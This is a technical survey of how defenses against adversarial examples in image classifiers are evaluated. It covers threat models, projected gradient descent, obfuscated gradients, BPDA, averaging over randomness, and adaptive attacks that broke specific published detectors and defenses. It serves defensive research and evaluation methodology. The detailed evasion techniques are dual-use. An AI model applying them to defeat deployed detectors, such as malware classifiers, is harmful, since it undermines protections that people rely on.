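# Standardized and Adaptive Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks

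## Adversarial examples, threat models and the repeated failure of defenses

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, within stated limits, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a deep network could misclassify an image after a barely perceptible change, found by maximizing the network's prediction error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. Researchers have since proposed hundreds of defenses, which are methods intended to keep a model correct on such inputs. Other researchers broke most of them soon after publication, usually because the original tests had used attacks that did not work properly. How to test defenses has since become a research topic itself.

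The usual illustration of an adversarial example is a photograph of a panda to which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern of noise in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. According to the caption of a reprint in *Convolutional neural networks*, a survey for radiologists, the noise changed the output of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%, with no difference visible to a person. The noise changed each value in the image by 0.007 on the network's scale, which is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

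Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect as the sum of many small changes. Suppose a model scores an image by multiplying each of its *n* input values by a weight and adding the results. An attacker who shifts every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. Each value moves by only ε, but the increase in the score grows with the number of values, and even a thumbnail image has thousands of them. Neural networks are not linear overall, but designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train.

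### Threat models and budgets

Any classifier fails if the attacker may do anything, such as replacing a picture of a panda with one of a gibbon. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which specifies the goals, knowledge and capabilities of the attacker the defense should withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one nobody can design an experiment that would refute a claim of robustness.

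An attacker's goal depends on the application. The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Someone who writes malware, for example, only wants a detector to classify it as harmless, and gains nothing if the detector flags a harmless program as malicious.

For images, the threat model usually limits the attacker to a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed under a chosen distance. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value in the image. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value.

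Image files store the red, green and blue values of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers commonly rescale to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel by up to eight steps in either direction, about 3% of the range. This is the usual budget on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes on which the field does much of its testing. The common ℓ2 budget there is 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, and so 3,072 colour values. An attacker can use the whole ℓ2 budget to change one value by half its range, or spread it evenly and change every value by slightly more than 2/255.

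Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers do not keep to such distance limits, but argue that a model that fails under these small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too. Critics of a defense must also keep to the limit it was claimed to withstand. An adversarial example within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 may be worth publishing, but it does not break a defense claimed to be robust to ℓ2 changes of at most 1.5 unless it also satisfies the ℓ2 limit.

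### Robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every allowed change. For a model *f* and *N* test inputs *xᵢ* with correct labels *yᵢ*:

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x_i,x')\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x')=y_i\right]$$

The term in brackets equals 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, and 𝒟 is the chosen distance. Because the formula takes the minimum, the model gets no credit for an input if it answers wrongly anywhere within the budget.

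Nobody can compute this by trying every allowed version of an image. At 8/255, each value has up to 17 settings, so one CIFAR-10 image has up to 17³⁰⁷² allowed versions, a number with about 3,780 digits. Random sampling does not help much. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

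Exploiting a network's structure makes verification easier only to a limited extent. Many networks consist of ReLU units, each of which passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that fixing which units are active makes the network linear and easy to analyse, but that *n* units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. *Reluplex* (2017), by the same group, had shown that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. The group's solver handled aircraft-control networks of 300 units each. Proofs are feasible for some image classifiers (certified robustness), but most defenses come with no proof.

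The remaining option is to attack the model and count how often it fails. For each test input, an attack searches within the allowed perturbation budget for a version that the model misclassifies. Finding one proves that the model is not robust at the original input. If the attack finds none, the tester counts the input as robust, although a better search might have succeeded. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack then defeats it on 300 of those. The tester reports 60% robust accuracy, but the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound, and a badly built attack makes that bound higher.

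Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point to a reported result whose flaw is clear from arithmetic alone. An earlier paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had reported 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.7. A budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell them apart. The earlier paper had used a one-step attack that did not find this.

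### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack needs a measure of how wrong the model is. A classifier computes one score per class, the logits *Z(x)*, and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class *y*:

$$L(\theta,x,y)=-\log F(x)_y,\qquad F(x)_i=\frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

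Here θ stands for the model's weights. A probability of 0.9 for the correct class gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Training changes the weights to lower this loss, while an attacker raises it by changing only the input.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input tells the attacker, for each value in the image, whether a small increase would make the loss go up or down. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every value by the full ε in the harmful direction, once. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

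$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)\right)$$

The attacker usually starts from a random point inside the budget, computes the gradient there, and moves each value by the step size α. The projection Π then maps the result back into the allowed set *x* + 𝒮. Under an ℓ∞ budget, this means clipping any value that differs from the original by more than ε. The attacker repeats the gradient step and projection a set number of times, and often reruns the whole procedure from other starting points.

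Mądry and colleagues measured the effect of the extra steps on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attack, which had 87.3% clean accuracy. Under attack at 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% with the one-step method, 50.0% with seven steps of PGD and 45.8% with twenty. These figures are successively tighter upper bounds on the same model's robust accuracy.

They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that there might be isolated points with higher loss that such a search does not reach. The conjecture also gives little assurance when a defense causes gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist.

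### What the attacker knows

PGD in this form requires white-box access, meaning the attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe outputs. One black-box method is to build adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope they transfer to the target. When Mądry and colleagues ran seven-step PGD on an independently trained copy of their network and fed the results to the original, the original's accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 50.0% under the direct attack. When the substitute was an ordinarily trained network, accuracy was 86.0%, barely below accuracy on clean inputs. Testing with only that last attack would have made the network look almost fully robust.

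Robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks, but not the reverse, so evaluators prefer the white-box setting. Kerckhoffs' principle, a cryptographic rule from 1883, also supports this preference. It holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows exactly how it works, because designs leak and someone can usually reconstruct them.

The principle still allows a defense to have a secret, such as a key. Carlini and colleagues accept one if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn anew for each input qualify, as long as the attacker knows their distribution. A single fixed random vector added to the model's outputs does not qualify, because the attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

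### Ten detectors

Many early defenses appeared effective until researchers designed attacks specifically for them. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on the output probabilities of an earlier one, reportedly cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner built new attacks that succeeded against it every time.

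By then some researchers had given up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker:

- a zero-knowledge attacker, who does not know that a detector is present;
- a perfect-knowledge attacker, who knows the detector and its parameters;
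- a limited-knowledge attacker, who knows the type of detector and how its owner trained it, but lacks the trained detector and the exact training data.

Six of the ten detectors were significantly weaker than their authors believed, even against an attacker who used a strong method but was unaware of the detector. One detector, a small network attached to the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and raised false alarms on 28% of ordinary images. Another detector relied on a statistical difference between normal and altered images of handwritten digits. The difference was in the border pixels, which are almost always black in that dataset and which attacks happened to change, and it disappeared on CIFAR-10.

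The perfect-knowledge attacker beat all ten detectors. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The basic technique merged the classifier and detector into one function with an extra "adversarial" class that scores highest exactly when the detector would raise an alarm. An ordinary targeted attack on the merged function then yields inputs that fool the classifier and pass the detector.

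The merged-function attack at first failed against one defense, which ran the network repeatedly with random units switched off and flagged inputs on which the answers disagreed. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to their own loss function, which was hard to optimize with gradient descent. They replaced it with the summed loss over many copies of the network, each with a different set of units switched off, and succeeded 98% of the time. Stopping after the first attempt would have made the defense look much stronger than it was. Carlini and Wagner still rated this defense the best of the ten, since on CIFAR-10 it forced changes five times larger, though still imperceptible.

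Researchers who propose a defense are badly placed to make that second attempt. When an attack on their own system fails, either the defense works or they have misapplied the attack, and the measured accuracy is the same in both cases. Carlini and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that "you are the easiest person to fool", and ask defenders to try as hard as they can to break their own design once it is finished. Beating existing attacks proves little. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) compares it to repairing a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places by shifting it 14 instead, which stops the old attack but makes the cipher no safer. In the 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues also reject the zero-knowledge test as a standard of success. Carlini and Wagner had included it only to show how weak some detectors were, and later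 regretted that papers could cite it as a respectable threat model.

Defenses kept failing after the detectors did. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes two later rounds, in which outside researchers circumvented seven of nine defenses accepted at a 2018 conference and then all thirteen in a set from 2018 to 2020.

### Adversarial training

One approach came through these rounds in reasonable shape. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated during training. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two layers:

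$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the allowed change δ that raises the loss most, while in the outer minimization the defender chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low. In practice, for each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current weights and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

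Adversarial training needs a strong attack to generate its training examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on one-step examples of handwritten digits and cut the error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. When Mądry and colleagues tried one-step training with large perturbation budgets, the network adapted to the narrow set of examples that the method produces and showed no robustness to PGD. Training on PGD examples instead produced a network with 45.8% accuracy under attack. Mądry and colleagues called this "far from satisfactory", published their code and invited others to attack the models.

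Defenses have improved slowly since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 98 robust CIFAR-10 models, published between 2018 and 2024, from the public leaderboard RobustBench. Under a fixed set of four attacks at 8/255, their mean robust accuracy is 53.44%, and the best model reaches 75.28% with 93.6% clean accuracy. The robust models' clean accuracy is on average 7.6 points lower than that of ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture. Training against one threat model also does not guarantee robustness under another.

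Larger models and more data will probably not close the rest of the gap. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that the techniques of its time could not solve the CIFAR-10 problem even with unlimited computing power. In its small human study, people classified about 90% of the attacked images correctly. The other tenth or so had changed enough that the original label no longer fitted, so 100% is not a sensible target at this perturbation budget.

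Researchers keep proposing alternatives to adversarial training. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a randomized model trained without adversarial examples, slightly above the best figure in Bunzel's survey. The paper's own evaluation produced this result, using a standard attack set adjusted for randomness. The figure is an upper bound, and a better-fitted attack could lower it.

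## How an attack is adapted to a defense

Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows the gradient of the loss, so it fails wherever the gradient is missing or misleading, even if adversarial examples are close by. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the simple example of an undefended classifier whose output scores are rounded very finely. The rounding leaves the predictions and the adversarial examples practically unchanged. But the rounded scores are flat almost everywhere, with tiny jumps in between, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. An attacker can remove the rounding step and attack the original classifier, or use finite differences to estimate the slope from scores at points far enough apart to span many jumps.

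Designers can mask gradients like this by accident. One published defense, which combined several classifiers through an error-correcting code, had a reported accuracy of 57% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Its implementation passed the scores through functions that largely cancelled out mathematically but made the gradients numerically unstable. When Tramèr and colleagues removed these functions and used a better-behaved loss, accuracy fell below 20%. When they also aimed the attack at each wrong class in turn, from several random starting points, accuracy fell below 5%.

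### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows directly from the design of a defense, and identifies three kinds.

Shattered gradients are gradients that don't exist or are incorrect. Rounding and other discontinuous operations cause them, and numerical instability can too.

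A defense that draws new random numbers for every input has stochastic gradients, so a gradient computed for one draw may be misleading for the next.

Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defense runs a long loop before classifying, for example by repeatedly refining the image with a second network. The gradient through this loop is a product of one factor per step. If each factor is 0.9, two hundred steps shrink the gradient to less than a billionth of its size.

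Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of gradient masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defense can mask gradients without showing these signs.

To see how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined the defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They left out two defenses that came with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security, which left nine papers claiming white-box robustness. One of the nine proposed a method for detecting adversarial examples that was not intended as a defense. The attacks kept to each paper's threat model and ran for between 100 and 10,000 steps of gradient descent, as many as they needed to converge. Seven of the nine papers relied on obfuscated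 gradients. Adapted attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

| Defense | How it works | Gradient problem | Dataset | Accuracy under adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Converts each colour value to a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compress the image, or rebuild parts of it | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
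| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs by their distances to neighbouring examples | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off units at random | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
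| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar one from an image generator | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds examples made against an earlier model | None | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and MNIST is a set of handwritten digits. The CIFAR-10 figures are for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, except the last, which is for 0.015. The table can't be used to rank the defenses because the distance measures and datasets differ too much. For example, Defense-GAN's 55% was measured on a much easier dataset than the one used for adversarial training's 47%.

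Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims for the two defenses in the bottom rows. However, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that adversarial training scales poorly to larger models.

### A differentiable stand-in on the backward pass

Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to attack defenses with shattered gradients. A network computes its output in a forward pass and its gradient in a backward pass, which runs from output to input. BPDA leaves the defense unchanged on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it replaces the part that has no useful gradient with a smooth function that behaves similarly.

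The simplest case is a defense that cleans the image with a function *g*, such as JPEG compression, before passing it to a classifier *f*. The cleaned image should look much like the original, so *g(x)* ≈ *x*, and the attacker can treat the derivative of *g* as 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

At each step the attacker cleans the current image x̂, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version, and uses that gradient to change the uncleaned image. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than usual, but the errors have little effect over many steps.

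The same method works for a troublesome layer anywhere in a network if the attacker can find a smooth function close to it. Keeping the real layer on the forward pass is important. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function in both directions, the attack on PixelDefend failed completely and the attack on thermometer encoding became many times less effective.

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of digits, each of which is 1 if the value exceeds a certain threshold and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the colour usually leaves the row as it was, so the gradient is zero. For the *k*-th of *l* digits, Athalye and colleagues used this stand-in on the backward pass:

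$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k=\min\left(\max\left(x-\tfrac{k}{l},\,0\right),\,1\right)$$

The substitute function is zero below the threshold and rises steadily above it, so it gives the attacker a direction in which to change the input. The defense's original evaluation used its own attack, built for the encoded inputs, and measured 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. With BPDA, accuracy was 1% at half that budget and 0% at the full budget.

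The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training alone achieved in the same comparison. The combined model had trained on examples from the designers' weaker attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

How well BPDA works depends on its stand-in. The local intrinsic dimensionality detector scored an image using its distances to its nearest neighbours in the network's inner layers. The score is differentiable, but its gradient describes only the current neighbours, which change as the image moves. The detector's proposers had failed to lower the score by gradient descent. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the classifier misclassified with high confidence. The detector classified 97% of them as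 harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

### Averaging over the defense's randomness

Attacks can handle stochastic gradients with Expectation over Transformation (EOT), a method that came from work on physical objects. A picture that fools a classifier from one angle often stops working when the camera moves. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) therefore optimized an object's surface pattern over many random viewpoints, lighting conditions and printing errors at once. They 3D-printed a turtle with such a pattern and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. An image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs and a turtle in two.

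A randomized defense presents the same problem, except that the defender applies the random change. If *t* is a random transformation drawn from a distribution *T*, the attacker wants an image that fools the classifier on average over *T*. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, which the attacker can estimate from *n* draws:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[f(t(x))\right]=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

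The attacker draws new random numbers at every step of PGD. To use EOT, the attacker needs to know only their distribution, not the values the defender will draw.

Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off some units in each layer, keeping those with large values more often. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. The 2018 study reduced its accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031 by averaging ten gradients per step and fixing a numerical problem. Accuracy was below 10% even when the attacker had to fool the model ten times out of ten.

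The random resizing and padding defense shows why the draws must be new each time. Its designers attacked it using a small, fixed set of resizing patterns and measured 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues concluded that the original attack had overfitted to its fixed set. EOT, which makes new draws each time, reduced accuracy to 0%, and the model gave every image the wrong label the attacker had chosen.

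The averaging must also happen inside the attack, at each step. A defense called Mixup Inference blends the input with several randomly chosen images and averages the model's outputs. Its designers ran PGD several times and averaged the resulting adversarial examples, and the defense had about 57% accuracy against this attack. But an average of several failed attacks is unlikely to succeed. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients over the random blends at every step, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%. The underlying adversarially trained model scored 42.5% without the defense.

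Some defenses require both BPDA and averaging over randomness. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. The original evaluation used BPDA to handle the reconstruction but did not average over the deletions. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced that attack, which reduced the defense's accuracy to 35%, and then reduced it to 15% by averaging 40 gradients per step. They could not get much lower even by attacking the classifier without its pre-processing, apparently because training on reconstructed images had made it slightly robust.

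### Loops and image generators

A third approach applies to defenses that run a long loop. The attacker can write the image as *x* = *h(z)*, where *h* is differentiable and produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged. The attacker then searches over *z* without having to compute a gradient through the loop.

Athalye and colleagues adapted an attack to Defense-GAN, which uses an image generator *G* to turn a list of numbers *z* into a picture of a digit. The defense searches for the *z* whose picture is closest to the input and classifies that picture instead. The attack found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which the designers had assumed would all be normal-looking digits. These examples required changes only 1.46 times as large as those needed against an undefended classifier.

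These examples would have defeated a perfect version of the defense. The real defense searches imperfectly and often replaces the adversarial image with a slightly different one, which undoes the attack. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA instead, which succeeded on 45% of images, the only partial success in their study. Defense-GAN's remaining 55% accuracy comes from its inaccurate search, so it is weak evidence for the idea behind the defense.

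### Thirteen defenses from later conferences

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses evaluated with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defenses accepted at three leading conferences, with each defense illustrating a different idea. They attacked these defenses under the threat models the designers had claimed, and all thirteen were substantially weaker than reported. The researchers contacted the designers of every defense, and the designers of twelve confirmed the results.

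"Nearly all" overstates the share, since four of the thirteen defenses came with no real analysis of adaptive attacks, according to the paper's own case studies. The other nine are more informative because their designers had usually tried to write an attack against their own defense but missed one that worked. The thirteen are not a random sample, so the result does not give a failure rate for the field, but Tramèr and colleagues did report every defense they had selected, whatever the outcome.

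A common mistake was to attack only part of the defense. One group defended against attackers who may change a limited number of pixels by any amount. Their defense compressed each image by keeping its strongest frequency components, then classified the reconstruction. They tested it on adversarial examples made for the classifier alone and showed that compression removed the effect. Tramèr and colleagues wrote the compression step in differentiable form and attacked the whole system. The median attack needed to change 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended model.

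In more complicated defenses, it can be better to attack only the part that decides the outcome. One "generative" classifier used three networks and calculated four quantities for each class, with random sampling throughout. PGD worked poorly against the full system. Tramèr and colleagues compared the four quantities and found that only one differed much between classes. Attacking only that quantity reduced accuracy to below 5% on CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

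The CIFAR-10 version of this defense also had a detector that rejected unusual outputs. It took its features from an ordinary pre-trained network, so the attackers altered each image until its features matched those of a real image from another class. This fooled both the classifier and the detector every time.

### k-Winners-Take-All

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) masked gradients on purpose in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*. They doubted that anyone could eliminate adversarial examples without losing accuracy, so they sought a network whose adversarial examples are "evasive rather than eliminated".

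Xiao and colleagues replaced the ReLU units in a network with a rule that keeps the *k* largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. In the most robust version, *k* is a tenth of the layer's size. A tiny change to the image can push one unit out of the top *k* and bring in another, which makes the output jump. They argued that BPDA would fail too, because the attacker would have to approximate the rule at every layer and the errors would accumulate. In their tests, an adversarially trained network kept 50.7% accuracy with the new rule and 43.6% with ReLU units.

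Tramèr and colleagues give the defense's reported accuracy as 50.0%. They began by running PGD for 400 steps, instead of the 40 used in the original evaluation. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. The cause was visible in a plot of the model's scores along a random direction, where the scores stayed roughly constant, jumped, and stayed constant again, all within changes of 0.1% to the input. The gradient was correct on each flat stretch but useless for predicting the scores beyond it.

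The attack therefore needed the slope over a wider area. Tramèr and colleagues estimated it by finite differences from 20,000 small random perturbations of the image. A standard estimate of this kind, with *M* perturbations in pairs on opposite sides of the image, is:

$$\hat{g}(x)=\frac{1}{M\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\left[L(x+\delta_j)-L(x-\delta_j)\right]\delta_j$$

Here each δⱼ is random noise with standard deviation σ, which was 8/255 in the attack. If the loss is higher at *x* + δⱼ than at *x* − δⱼ, the estimate moves towards δⱼ. Over thousands of pairs the jumps average out, leaving the general slope. (The longer version of the paper describes finite differences in its text but prints a formula that averages gradients at the perturbed points. The two are not equivalent for this model, because gradients ignore the jumps.)

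With 100 steps of PGD, this means about two million evaluations per image. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%, and to 0% for a version without adversarial training. The new rule therefore removed nearly all the robustness that adversarial training normally provides, probably because the attack used in training rarely worked on this network, as with thermometer encoding. The effect was milder for ME-Net, whose adversarially trained model scored 32%, compared with over 40% for adversarial training alone.

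Xiao and colleagues had also tried black-box attacks, using adversarial examples made on other networks, and took the attacks' low success rate as a good sign. Tramèr and colleagues reply that even the best attacks of this type usually succeed less than half the time. These attacks can therefore rarely disprove a claim of 50% accuracy.

### The Odds are Odd

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, built a detector on the idea that noise affects adversarial examples differently from ordinary images. It compares the model's logits before and after adding random noise δ. Let *y* be the class that the model predicts without noise, and let *mᵢ(x)* be its lead over another class *i*, which is the logit of *y* minus the logit of *i*. Tramèr and colleagues split the detector's statistic into two parts:

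$$\bar{\Delta}_{y,i}(x)=s_1+s_2,\qquad s_1=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[m_i(x+\delta)\right],\qquad s_2=m_i(x)$$

The first part is minus the average lead with noise, so it is large when noise often changes the prediction to class *i*. The second part is the lead without noise. Their sum is the average amount by which noise reduces the lead. The detector rejects the image if this sum exceeds a threshold for any class.

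Roth and colleagues' detector caught 99.1% of ordinary PGD examples on their largest CIFAR-10 network. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, and the detector still caught 71.4%. They concluded that even an attacker who knew about the defense could not evade it.

Their attack handled the randomness correctly but optimized the wrong objective. PGD maximizes the loss, which gives the wrong class an unusually large lead and so makes *s₂* large. Averaging over noise reduces *s₁* but not *s₂*. Attacks that search for the smallest possible change stop very close to the boundary between two classes, where noise easily changes the prediction, so *s₁* is large instead.

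To pass the detector, an adversarial example needs the same confidence and the same stability under noise as an ordinary image. Tramèr and colleagues chose an ordinary image *xₜ* from another class and used PGD to make the altered image's logits match it:

$$\min_{x'}\;\left\lVert z(x')-z(x_t)\right\rVert_2^2$$

Matching the logits of another class always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the examples. When Tramèr and colleagues also used EOT to average this objective over the noise, the detector caught none, which is below its false-alarm rate on ordinary images. Matching logits might not work if the underlying classifier were adversarially trained, because imitating another class's logits is then much harder. They leave that combination as an open question.

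### Choosing what to maximize

Another defense changes the training loss. Its network turns an image into a vector *g(x)*, and each class has a fixed target vector μᵢ. Training moves each image's vector towards the target for its class, and the model predicts the class whose target is nearest. The designers tested it with standard attacks on the cross-entropy loss, using the negative distances to the targets as logits.

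Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the largest logit was usually near 0 and all the others near −200, a gap so large that cross-entropy gives PGD very little gradient. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%, which was suspicious because rescaling the logits does not change any prediction. They then minimized ‖*g(x)* − μᵢ‖² instead of cross-entropy, moving the image's vector *g(x)* directly towards each wrong target μᵢ in turn. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031.

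A loss can also be easy to optimize but measure the wrong thing. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, an attack can fail even if it finds the true maximum.

Their clearest example is a defense they had expected to be robust. It adds one adversarially trained detector per class to an ordinary classifier. If the classifier predicts "dog", the dog detector scores the image, and the system rejects the image if the score is too low. The designers' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. Only the detector for the predicted class affects whether the image is rejected, so the attack could use its perturbation budget to raise the cat detector's score while the classifier still predicted "dog", and the system would reject the image.

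Tramèr and colleagues chose a target class *t* in advance and used a loss with two stages:

$$L(x',t)=\begin{cases}z(x')_t-\max_{i\neq t}z(x')_i & \text{if this is below }\kappa\\[4pt] h_t(x') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the first stage, the attack makes the classifier predict a wrong class *t* by a small margin κ. In the second, it raises *hₜ*, the score of the detector for that class. The attack runs once for each wrong class and keeps the best result. It reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% with the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary images. A second version of the defense used only the detectors and predicted whichever class scored highest. An attack could increase the designers' loss by raising every detector's score equally, which didn't change the prediction. Attacking with a better loss reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%.

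### Keeping the attack simple

Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks than the defenses' designers had, and they consider the value of simplicity their most important lesson. Each term added to an attack's loss function can conflict with the others, and when a complicated attack fails, it is hard to tell why.

One detector, similar in spirit to that of Roth and colleagues, accepted an image only if its prediction stayed the same under random noise and it was close enough to a class boundary for a few steps of gradient descent to cross it. The detector's designers attacked it with a sum of four loss terms. Two of the terms were not differentiable and needed BPDA, which Tramèr and colleagues regard as a last resort in such cases.

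Their own attack started with an adversarial example that the model misclassified with high confidence. They then searched along the straight line between it and the original image. If a point passed the noise test but was too far from the boundary, they moved closer. If it was close enough to the boundary but failed the noise test, they moved away from it. They halved the interval each time and usually found a point that passed both tests. Accuracy dropped to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the examples.

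Sometimes a standard attack only needs better settings. One defense trained a group of networks to give varied predictions, without obscuring the gradients. Its designers tested several attacks, but most were close relatives of PGD, which they ran for only ten steps. They reported 48% accuracy at a budget of 0.01. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%, then running 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and making three attempts per image reduced it to 7%. A newer attack, which starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original, reduced it to zero. That attack did not exist when the defense was published, but PGD alone would have shown that the defense was weak.

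The 2018 study had to develop new techniques such as BPDA. Two years later, testers already had the tools they needed but often applied them without working out how a particular defense might fail. Tramèr and colleagues therefore describe the remaining problem as "methodological rather than technical". Many testers reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense. Tramèr and colleagues warn against this because, for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. They recommend reusing earlier attacks only as a basic check, and argue that people must design adaptive attacks by hand, a view that later work on automated attacks disputes.

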